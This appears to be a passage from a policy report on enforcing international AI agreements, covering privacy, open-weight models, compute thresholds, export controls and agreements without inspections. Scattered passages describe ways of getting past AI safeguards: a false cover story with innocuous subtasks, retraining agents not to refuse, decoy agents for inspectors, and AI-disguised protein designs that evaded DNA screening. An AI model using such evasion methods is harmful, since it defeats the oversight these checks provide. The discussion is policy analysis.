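A company that rents a thousand chips can reasonably expect questions about its owners, but people who tell a chatbot about an illness or a failing marriage expect some privacy, and the law gives them a good deal of it. In 2014 the European Union's highest court struck down a law that made telecoms companies store records of everyone's communications, even though the records didn't include their content. A year later it held that giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy. A treaty that let governments search every conversation would probably fail in that court.

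In the United States, the Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. A provider that chooses to scan its own service therefore doesn't need a warrant. If a law required the scanning, a court might treat the provider as the government's agent, and the rules on warrants could then apply to conversations as they do to premises. Congress has avoided this problem in its law on images of child abuse, which requires online companies to report the images they find but not to look for them. A law to implement an AI treaty could copy this approach, but then a provider that never looked would not be in breach.

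American bank records have less protection because the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that customers have no constitutional right to privacy in them. In 2018 the Court declined to apply the same reasoning to records of where people's phones had been, and it might well also decline to apply it to private conversations with an AI model.

Once a provider keeps messages for one purpose, other people will want them. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including those users had deleted, because newspapers suing the company over copyright wanted to search them for evidence. OpenAI had to keep storing them until September.

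Governments may want users' messages in order to find their critics. In 2004 a Chinese journalist, Shi Tao, used a Yahoo account to send abroad the government's instructions on how to cover the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Yahoo gave the authorities information about the account, as Chinese law required, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. A treaty against AI-written propaganda would let such a government cite an international duty when it asked for names. The misuses that Anthropic reported in September 2026 already included surveillance systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents.

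Drafters could limit the danger by requiring providers to report only a few severe harms, such as weapons that could kill large numbers of people, and by letting each country's police deal with its own suspects. The treaty organisation would receive the number of cases but not the names. Keeping the list of harms short would also reduce the number of false flags.

### Would one government believe another's companies?

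China would have little reason to believe an American provider's assurance that nobody was using its models against China. American law can compel the provider to help American intelligence agencies and to keep that help secret. China's 2017 intelligence law requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so the United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese provider. Dodge and Hochberg go further and say that proprietary models make effective verification impossible.

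The 2025 espionage case shows how a dispute might go. Anthropic's public account doesn't name the victims or include technical evidence that outsiders could use to check who the hackers were. Anthropic may have had good reasons for this, such as protecting the victims. But if it had accused China under a treaty, China could have denied it, and the other parties would have had to decide whom to believe.

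Foreign inspectors could judge a provider's checks without seeing any real conversations. They could run the classifiers on prepared requests, or use test accounts as the researchers did with the firms that set up companies. If a provider let through half of the requests about nerve agents, its checks would clearly be inadequate. But the inspectors couldn't establish whether the provider switches the checks off for its own country's intelligence service.

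US export policy offers a small precedent for relying on companies in a rival country. Since January 2026 the United States has been willing to consider licences to sell certain advanced chips in China, on conditions that include know-your-customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). These conditions are terms of sale, though, and the American government can stop issuing licences whenever it loses confidence in them.

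### An agent that refuses to break the treaty

Governments that don't trust each other's monitoring might build the treaty into the AI systems they use. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on international law, proposes this for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A treaty-following agent would follow its government's instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty.

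Suppose the United States and China agree not to use AI agents to attack each other's power grids. An American officer tells an agent to find a way into the control system of a Chinese power station. The agent checks the order against the treaty and refuses, but continues to follow the officer's other instructions. China gets some assurance about how American agents behave without reading the officer's orders, which no military would allow.

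The idea builds on AI companies' existing practice of training models to follow written principles. One company has advertised a military model trained partly on the laws of war. Under the article's proposal, an agent's acts would count as those of the state that deployed it, so a government couldn't escape responsibility by blaming its software. States wouldn't have to treat the agent as a legal person.

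Verifying the commitment may be the hardest part, although the article describes it as verifiable. China would have to know that the agent in use was the one that had passed its tests. Inspectors can compare the fingerprints of two files, but only if they have access to the computers, which might be inside an American military command. A government could also show inspectors an obedient agent and keep another that had never been trained on the treaty.

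An agent can refuse only what it recognises as a breach. In the 2025 campaign, the hackers got round Claude's training with a false story and a series of small, innocent-looking tasks. The same method might work on a treaty-following agent, and its own government could supply a much more convincing story, backed by official documents. A government that holds the model weights could also train the agent not to refuse.

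Even an honest agent would have to interpret the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, the words of a treaty have their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, but governments still disagree about what that meaning is. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, couldn't agree on what a "heavy" missile was, and an agent trained on American legal papers would probably have favoured the American definition. The article considers letting agents apply the Vienna rules, or giving a treaty its own rules of interpretation, with a tribunal to settle disputes. A tribunal could correct a misreading for future cases, but an agent in the middle of a cyberattack couldn't wait for its ruling.

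The proposal covers agents that states deploy and leaves agents deployed by companies and private users for later. For these, a treaty could require providers to train their models to refuse a short list of acts. This would apply to every user without anyone reading their conversations, and an innocent person who was refused would lose only an answer. A poisoner would probably still get an answer about insecticide, because chemists need the same information. The refusals would also last only while the model stayed on the provider's computers, since anyone with a copy of the weights can retrain it.

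## What happens when people run models on their own machines?

The man who wants to poison his business partner can download an open-weight model, disconnect his computer from the internet and ask about the stolen insecticide. No classifier screens the question, no company keeps a record of it, and he has no account to close.

A developer can't undo the release of a model's weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the abilities the developer permanently loses: watching for misuse, banning users, improving the safeguards in everyone's copy and withdrawing the model. Anthropic took Fable 5 away from all its users in one evening, which it couldn't have done if they had held copies of the weights. Users can also alter the safeguards of a model they have downloaded.

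Many people still use open-weight models through a provider, often the developer's own service, and a treaty could give that provider the same duties as any other. But a customer who dislikes the checks can run the same model on their own machine, and then there is no provider to do the checks the treaty would require.

### Four months behind, or ten

Checks at providers are more useful if the providers' models can do things that downloadable ones can't. Researchers usually express this difference as a lag, the time since the best closed models reached the best open-weight model's current score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such measurements. AISI produced the July figure in this table, and Epoch AI produced the others.

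| What the test measured | Lag of the best open-weight models | Date |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 4 months | May 2026 |
| Hacking | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months | September 2026 |
| Hacking | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks and some longer simulated attacks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found GLM-5.2 roughly level overall with a closed model from six months before. It also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology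 than the American models in its comparison.

Newer open-weight models look closer still on some tests. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model scored 55 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. On 1 December, Amazon (2026) released its own open-weight model, Ergo, and published results for Ergo and its rivals, including Mistral Large 4 from France.

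| Model | Weights | Public coding test, DeepSWE (%) | Amazon's private tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | Open | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 59.1 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 71.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 71.2 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 69.2 | 55.3 |

Kimi and Ergo beat every closed model here on the public test but fall well behind the two newest on the private one. Amazon wrote the private tasks, so they may suit Ergo, but other comparisons show the same pattern. Across 17 sets of tests, *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a test they have seen. Even on Amazon's private tasks, Kimi and Ergo did better than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. A treaty that relied on providers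 of closed models to keep dangerous abilities out of reach would therefore depend on their lead over open models, which is less than a year.

### What fits on a desk

Most people couldn't run these models at home. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), and TrustList's *Ergo launch* lists its smallest version at 626 gigabytes. A top gaming card holds 32 gigabytes, so a user would need 20 to hold the file. Eight H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, would barely hold it and would cost about $250,000 at 2025 prices.

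Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the model in the three-trillion-weight class. At half a byte per weight, it takes up about 1.5 terabytes, which requires the memory of 19 H100s. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep at most 16 outside a monitored site, so their limit could affect people who only want to run the biggest models rather than train them.

People can run smaller models on their home computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag may be longer in everyday use, because developers often tune small models to particular tests. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* shows a similar trend up to May 2026, with the score of the best model for a laptop doubling about every 10.7 months although the laptops hardly changed.

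Two techniques explain much of this. A model can be divided into parts and use only a few of them for each piece of a word. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, has 284 billion weights but uses 13 billion at a time. Developers can also store each weight less precisely. Reducing the storage from 16 bits per weight to three shrinks this model from 568 gigabytes to about 107, which fits in the memory of an expensive laptop.

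### A limit that covers less every year

A fixed limit on the computing used to train a model goes out of date as better methods reduce the amount needed, a problem sometimes called threshold drift.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives three estimates of how fast LLM algorithms improve. Epoch AI calculated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei guessed at a fourfold improvement each year, or halving every six months. A third group estimated a threefold improvement each year, or halving every seven and a half months, but it used the prices of open models, so its figure measures progress in training less directly.

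Suppose a model with some worrying ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, and the requirement halves every eight months. After *t* months it is

10²⁵ ÷ 2^(*t*/8).

The next table also shows how long 16 H100s, running at 40% of their top speed, would need to train it.

| Time from now | Training needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁵ FLOP | 50 years |
| 1 year | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 17 years |
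| 2 years | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 6 years |
| 3 years | 4.4 × 10²³ | 2.2 years |
| 5 years | 5.5 × 10²² | 100 days |

A treaty that banned training above 10²⁴ FLOP would stop covering this model after about 27 months, or 20 months if Amodei's guess is right. The last row assumes the trend continues for five years, which is not guaranteed.

Something like this has already happened to the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and scores it 126 on its index of ability. It estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and scores it 146. The law therefore presumes that GPT-4 poses a systemic risk, but doesn't presume this of DeepSeek-V3.2, although it is more capable.

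The parties could keep up by halving the limit every eight months, but they would then be inspecting smaller and smaller developers and, after some years, university laboratories. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods. That might slow the shift to smaller developers, but it would mean policing what scientists study and publish.

These limits apply to training. Somebody who downloads a finished model only runs it, which takes far too little computing to reach them. Running a model is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

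### Before the weights go out

Once a developer publishes a model, nobody can control every copy of it. There are few organisations to watch just before that point. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Amazon, Meta and Mistral publish theirs from the United States and France.

Some developers already offer a model as a service before publishing its weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the gap was about two weeks, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were on Hugging Face on 5 November.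 A treaty could require such a gap and let outside testers examine the model during it. Two weeks is short for a serious test, and the developer would have to accept that the results might prevent it from publishing the weights.

Developers can also change a model before they publish it. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). This is one of the few precautions that still apply when people run a model on their own machines, since monitoring and bans only work on the provider's computers.

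A rule on publication fails if a single capable developer ignores it. Suppose ten developers could build a model with a certain dangerous ability, and each has a 10% chance of publishing it within a year. The chance that all ten hold back is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

So the rule would have to bind nearly all of them, and the governments that matter most haven't made up their minds. In July 2026 Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, saw signs that both Washington and Beijing wanted to rein in open-weight models. Washington seemed ready to blacklist some Chinese technology companies, and Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions. Yet in a speech that month, Xi Jinping called for more open source as well as for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that China wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them.

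The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that a safety review means little unless the government can also ban models that fail it, including open-weight ones. It quotes the writer Tony Peng's objection that people around the world share published weights within minutes, so an American ban would mostly stop law-abiding Americans.

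### An encryption program in a book

A government can order hosting sites to remove a model after it is published. Most people would then find the model harder to get, but the people a treaty is meant to guard against would probably still get it. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum, and Meta's takedown requests didn't stop the copying. Even the 626 gigabytes of Ergo would take less than an hour and a half to download at a gigabit per second.

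The United States has tried before to stop software from leaving the country. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. American export rules treated strong encryption as a munition, and prosecutors investigated him for about three years after copies turned up abroad. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which the rules didn't cover. Volunteers later carried a printed copy of a newer version to Europe and scanned it. Prosecutors dropped the investigation in 1996, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of the controls. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, finds that export controls have generally fared far worse on digital goods than on physical ones.

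Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model when they publish it, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. These are most likely to be places where a government still has a company or a physical object to regulate. It could require a licence before a developer publishes a particularly dangerous model. It could also control the chips that people need to run large models for many users, as the American rule on rented chips already does for Chinese companies.

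Checks on people who run models at large scale would catch some misuse. AISI estimated that one of its long simulated attacks cost about $46 in computing with GLM-5.2. A gang that wanted to make 10,000 such attempts would need about $460,000 of computing, and the company renting it the chips could ask who it was. The checks might miss a gang with one target, because it would be a very small customer and the company might never see what it was computing. They would also miss the poisoner, who wouldn't need to rent a machine.

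An article in Just Security is more sceptical, arguing that export controls on open models would not fully stop them from spreading and would damage innovation and American influence. President Biden's export rule for model weights, which the Trump administration abandoned in 2025, covered only closed models. The article suggests assessing each model's risk and choosing how to release it accordingly. That also requires a decision before publication, so a sceptic of export controls could support a treaty that allowed the release of most models and held back a few.

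American courts might still object to licensing model weights. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that licensing the export of encryption source code violated the right to free speech, though the court later withdrew that ruling. Nobody knows whether model weights count as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme regardless.

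### What a ban on publication would cost

People who want open weights have good reasons. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company. A business can build on one without worrying that the provider will change or retire it. Researchers can study its internal workings, and AISI needs access to weights for some of its safety work. Open models also put pressure on prices. In AISI's long tests, GLM-5.2 cost about half as much to run as the closed models it matched.

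Independence may matter more to governments. On 13 June 2026, the day after the American order on Anthropic's models, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model that any company could run on its own hardware. A day later, according to Lawfare, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on one from Alibaba. Countries without a leading developer had just seen a service go offline around the world because of one American letter. They would be unlikely to sign a treaty that left them with only such services.

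Supporters of restriction reply that nobody can undo the release of a model, because the danger lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy. Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk, told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that defenders need open models too, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach.

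Each side is right, but about different models. The hospital and the business would lose a great deal under a ban on all capable open models, but little if developers held back only a model that could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. However, the tests for identifying such a model are still poor.

### Searching a billion computers

A government that wanted to stop people running models they already had would need to look inside private computers. It could order manufacturers to install software that searched for forbidden files. In 2021, Apple planned a similar system that would compare photos on people's iPhones with known images of child abuse before the photos were uploaded to its servers. Security experts warned that governments would demand searches for other material, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

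Such a search would work badly for AI models. An owner can change a file's exact fingerprint by altering one number in it, and a computer that never goes online can't send a report. Companies sell tens of millions of graphics cards each year, mostly for games, so owning one doesn't show that someone runs AI models, and most of the intrusion would fall on honest users.

### A parcel of DNA

Someone who gets dangerous advice from a model at home usually still has to do something in the physical world or on someone else's network to cause harm, and a treaty could put its checks there.

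Anyone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence, for example, will probably need DNA from a company that makes it to order. In 2006 journalists at the *Guardian* had a short fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. Many suppliers now compare orders with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and ask who the customer is. An industry group has organised this since 2009, but for years most governments left it voluntary, so a buyer could look for a supplier that didn't check. A treaty could require every party to make all its suppliers screen orders. But researchers at Microsoft reported in 2025 that AI tools could disguise the designs of dangerous proteins from the screening software. After suppliers updated the software, it caught nearly all of the designs most likely to work.

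Checks on DNA orders work whether the customer used an open model, a closed one or a textbook. They also don't affect people who only ask questions. There are far fewer DNA suppliers than AI users, and inspectors could test the suppliers by placing orders under false names.

The poisoner has stolen his insecticide, so he needs no supplier. A government would do better to ask how he got it than which software he consulted, and the same is true of the compound that Carol Anne Bond took from her employer.

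### Time to prepare

Even if nobody can contain the use of AI, governments can build resilience to make its misuse less damaging. Open-weight models lag the best closed models by four to seven months, which AISI describes as a period when defenders with the closed models can repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. AI Frontiers similarly argues that export controls provide time that somebody then has to use. The commentary calls for existing bodies, such as medicines regulators and the aviation organisation, to adapt their rules to AI instead of waiting for a new inspectorate.

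Mozilla publishes each security fix for its Firefox browser in the program's public code before the finished update reaches users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had used such fixes to work out attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. A victim would have had to click only once. Mozilla can reduce this danger by shortening the wait between the fix and the update. It can do this without a treaty and without knowing who is running GLM 5.3.

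Other defenders are slower. Papadatos says that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a gang of extortionists can. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England's health service, many of which hadn't installed the fix or were running old software. A new disease would be harder still to prepare for. Even the first authorised Covid vaccine with full trial results, which was developed exceptionally fast, took nearly eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence.

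Resilience therefore works well against attacks on software that one company can update, but poorly against harms that spread faster than anyone can respond. Delaying publication helps more against those harms. If a treaty kept the weights of one especially dangerous model private for an extra year, defenders would have 16 to 19 months to prepare instead of four to seven.

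## Could an agreement work without inspections?

Governments could also promise not to use AI in certain ways, without restricting the models themselves. Klyman and Piliero favour this approach. They doubt that anyone can stop AI from spreading, but think "state behaviors can nonetheless be constrained", as they have been at sea and in space. Such an agreement would cover the conduct of the states that joined it, and nobody would have to enter a data centre or read a user's messages.

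One proposal is for the United States and China to issue a joint statement limiting the use of AI in influence operations, which are secret attempts by a government to sway opinion in another country. Governments could also warn each other of dangerous AI incidents and of the start of large training runs. They could take responsibility for their companies' conduct, as they do for activities in space under the Outer Space Treaty. Rivals could also share safety technology. The United States did this with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without the right code from using a nuclear weapon. The Soviet Union had its own reasons to want such locks, so sharing the technology was worthwhile even without inspectors.

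Klyman and Piliero cite several earlier agreements in support, but don't examine how well each one worked. The records differ a great deal.

### Warships in each other's way

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other, cut across each other's bows and aimed their guns at one another. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which requires commanders to keep well clear of the other side's ships, not to simulate attacks on them and to signal what they are doing. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft on the high seas.

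The agreement doesn't limit how many ships a navy has or how it arms them. Klyman and Piliero think this makes it more durable, because new technology doesn't make it outdated.

Dangerous encounters became rarer but didn't stop. In October 1973 the superpowers backed opposite sides in a Middle Eastern war and their fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean, but commanders mostly kept to the rules. In 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ships off Crimea, where the governments disagreed about the right of passage. Naval officers from both countries met every year to discuss complaints about such incidents, usually without publicity.

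### Stealing for companies, and stealing for spies

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking. The pledge covered only theft meant to give companies a commercial advantage. Each government could keep hacking the other for military and political secrets, something neither wanted to stop doing. The pledge wouldn't have forbidden the breach the United States discovered that year, in which hackers widely believed to be Chinese took the records of about 22 million people from its personnel office.

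FireEye, a security company, reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen steeply. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The United States had just charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in 2015 it threatened sanctions. The pledge may therefore have confirmed a change that was already under way.

The pledge didn't last, either. In November 2018 an official at the National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond what it allowed. A month later prosecutors charged two Chinese men with stealing from dozens of companies in association with China's intelligence service. By then the United States had already imposed tariffs in a trade war with China, so the threat of punishment was probably a weaker deterrent.

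### Anthrax and the story about bad meat

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which now has nearly 190 parties, forbids them to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, partly because they added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union joined the convention but expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. Western governments learned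 how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

From 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention worked on a protocol that would have added declarations and site visits. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American biotechnology companies and defence laboratories.

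Klyman and Piliero think the convention could still be a feasible model for AI. They suggest sorting laboratories into tiers by how worrying they are, and giving separate agencies the power to authorise them and shut them down. A government could do this at home, but the convention doesn't require it, and a national agency wouldn't have stopped a programme its own government was running.

### What helped a promise to hold

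| | Incidents at Sea | Pledge on commercial hacking | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the victim see a breach? | Yes, at once | Often, but months later | Rarely |
| Did both sides gain? | Yes, fewer collisions | Mainly the United States | Yes, if both complied |
| Could the victim respond quickly? | Yes, with the same manoeuvre | No, it had to prepare charges or sanctions | No |
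| What did compliance cost? | Very little | China gave up a cheap source of technology | Little for most states, a prized weapon for the Soviet Union |

Navies gave up little by keeping the naval agreement, a captain could photograph a ship that cut him off, and any collision might sink either vessel. The convention on biological weapons had only the first of these advantages. Most governments seem to have complied because they didn't want the weapons, but the convention couldn't restrain one that did.

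### Acts of governments

Klyman and Piliero suggest several promises for AI, and giving notice of large training runs is the one most like the naval agreement. The biggest undeclared sites are visible from space, though smaller ones aren't. A short notice would require the sender to give up little beyond some information about its timetable.

A promise about influence operations would probably fail as the 2015 pledge did. Victims can see the messages but not who sent them. In 2023 Meta removed more than 7,700 Facebook accounts that it linked to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. In 2024 Reuters reported that the American military had used fake accounts to discredit a Chinese Covid vaccine in the Philippines. Each country would gain if the other stopped, but would have to give up something it finds useful, and AI makes these campaigns cheaper to run.

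Governments might keep a promise never to let AI launch nuclear weapons, even though outsiders wouldn't know if they broke it. Few leaders would want to hand over that decision, just as most countries don't make biological weapons because they don't want them. Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Hackers for hire and hackers left alone

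A government's promise about its own conduct doesn't cover a man who asks a model how to poison his business partner. It may not always cover people who work for the government only some of the time. American prosecutors have alleged that i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company whose files leaked in 2024, sometimes broke into computers on the orders of Chinese police and intelligence officers, and sometimes did so on its own initiative and then offered the officers the stolen data. A ban on conduct that a government directs would cover the break-ins the officers ordered. The others are harder to classify, though a victim might trace both kinds to the same office.

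AI makes this worse, because a small company can now attempt work that used to need a large team. A government can also more easily deny involvement in work that a private citizen could plausibly have done alone.

Governments can instead promise to act against private offenders when another country asks. In May 2021 a criminal gang forced Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the American East Coast's fuel, to shut down. President Biden said he had no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that the gang's software was in Russia and Moscow had some responsibility to deal with it. In January 2022 Russia said it had arrested members of another gang, REvil, at the United States' request. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation soon ended.

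A government that asks another for help can tell whether it gets any. An AI agreement could give each party, say, three days to answer a request about an account used for attacks, and ten days to report what it has done. Nobody would have to search users' conversations in advance, since the request would name a suspect account. But a government that secretly employed the suspect could meet both deadlines with a false answer.

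### A telephone line for AI accidents

The United States and China have the beginnings of an agreement without inspections. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI". The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

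The statements commit the two countries politically to setting up the channel, but they aren't a treaty and don't list anything either side must report. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House didn't define an incident. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

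On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent still described the US-China AI incident channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

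The staffing matters because calls between these two governments have gone unanswered before. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

If one side kept quiet about an incident, the other might never find out. In April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl nuclear accident until workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, governments negotiated a convention requiring early warning of such accidents. An AI model that escaped its developer's control could do a lot of damage before anyone abroad traced it to its source.

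### A human being involved

On 19 November Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told an American television channel that they had agreed humans should take part in military decisions using AI. He ranked this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The public knows about this promise from Bessent's account, and he worded it in more than one way. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview he said that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Some warships already have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would be too slow. The first version would seem to forbid those guns, while the second would allow them and would also allow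 a drone to pick its own targets during a battle that a general has ordered.

"Involved" is just as vague. An officer who approved a computer's list of 1,000 targets in one minute would have been involved in the decision. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). On the evidence so far, the understanding isn't legally binding. A foreign government would also have trouble learning of a breach, because wreckage might show which weapon hit a building but not how long anyone had considered the strike.

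While human commanders do the job well, each side gives up little by keeping its promise to have a human in the decision. If AI systems come to react much faster than people, keeping that promise could mean losing a battle, and each side would have more reason to suspect the other of cheating.

### Two more years in Geneva

Far more countries took part in the talks on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks are held under the 1980 convention on inhumane weapons, which also produced the ban on blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, the convention's 128 parties told a group of government experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. The parties won't decide whether to make it binding until the drafting is done, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*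 (2026).

Austria, Brazil and five other countries had wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol. A campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, but the convention's parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. The United States preferred voluntary rules. Russia argued that existing laws of war were enough, and its procedural objections forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. Israel was also opposed, according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

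The Swiss chair called the result of the talks a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in a statement published as the conference was ending, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had hoped for a binding agreement by the end of 2026 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

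The experts can build on a report on three years of work, which they adopted by consensus in September, according to a United Nations transcript. The draft text they had been discussing calls for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. That is more demanding than having a human "involved", though governments could argue for years about how much control each context requires.

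For now, the decision in Geneva doesn't restrict any weapon. Even a binding protocol would be hard to check if it regulated a drone's software instead of its size.

Some observers want willing countries to negotiate elsewhere, without the consensus rule. Canada and others did this with landmines after the same convention failed to ban them in 1996. They finished a treaty the next year, and more than 160 countries eventually joined it, though not the United States, Russia or China. The treaty has no routine inspections, but mines stay in the ground, where clearance teams find them. Most members complied for decades. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left after Russia invaded Ukraine, because they decided they might need mines.

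### If the other side is lying

Promises without inspections mostly restrain governments that meant to keep them anyway. Dodge and Hochberg make a similar complaint about treaties with inspections, and it applies more strongly to treaties without them, because a government that cheats is less likely to be caught. Their best evidence is that the Soviet Union built more biological weapons after the United States gave up its own.

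The lack of inspections hurt the honest side in another way. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed the Americans had really stopped. The United States had no accepted way to prove it had, and Soviet officials could use their suspicions to justify their own work. Beijing might likewise disbelieve an American promise to keep humans in charge of military AI.

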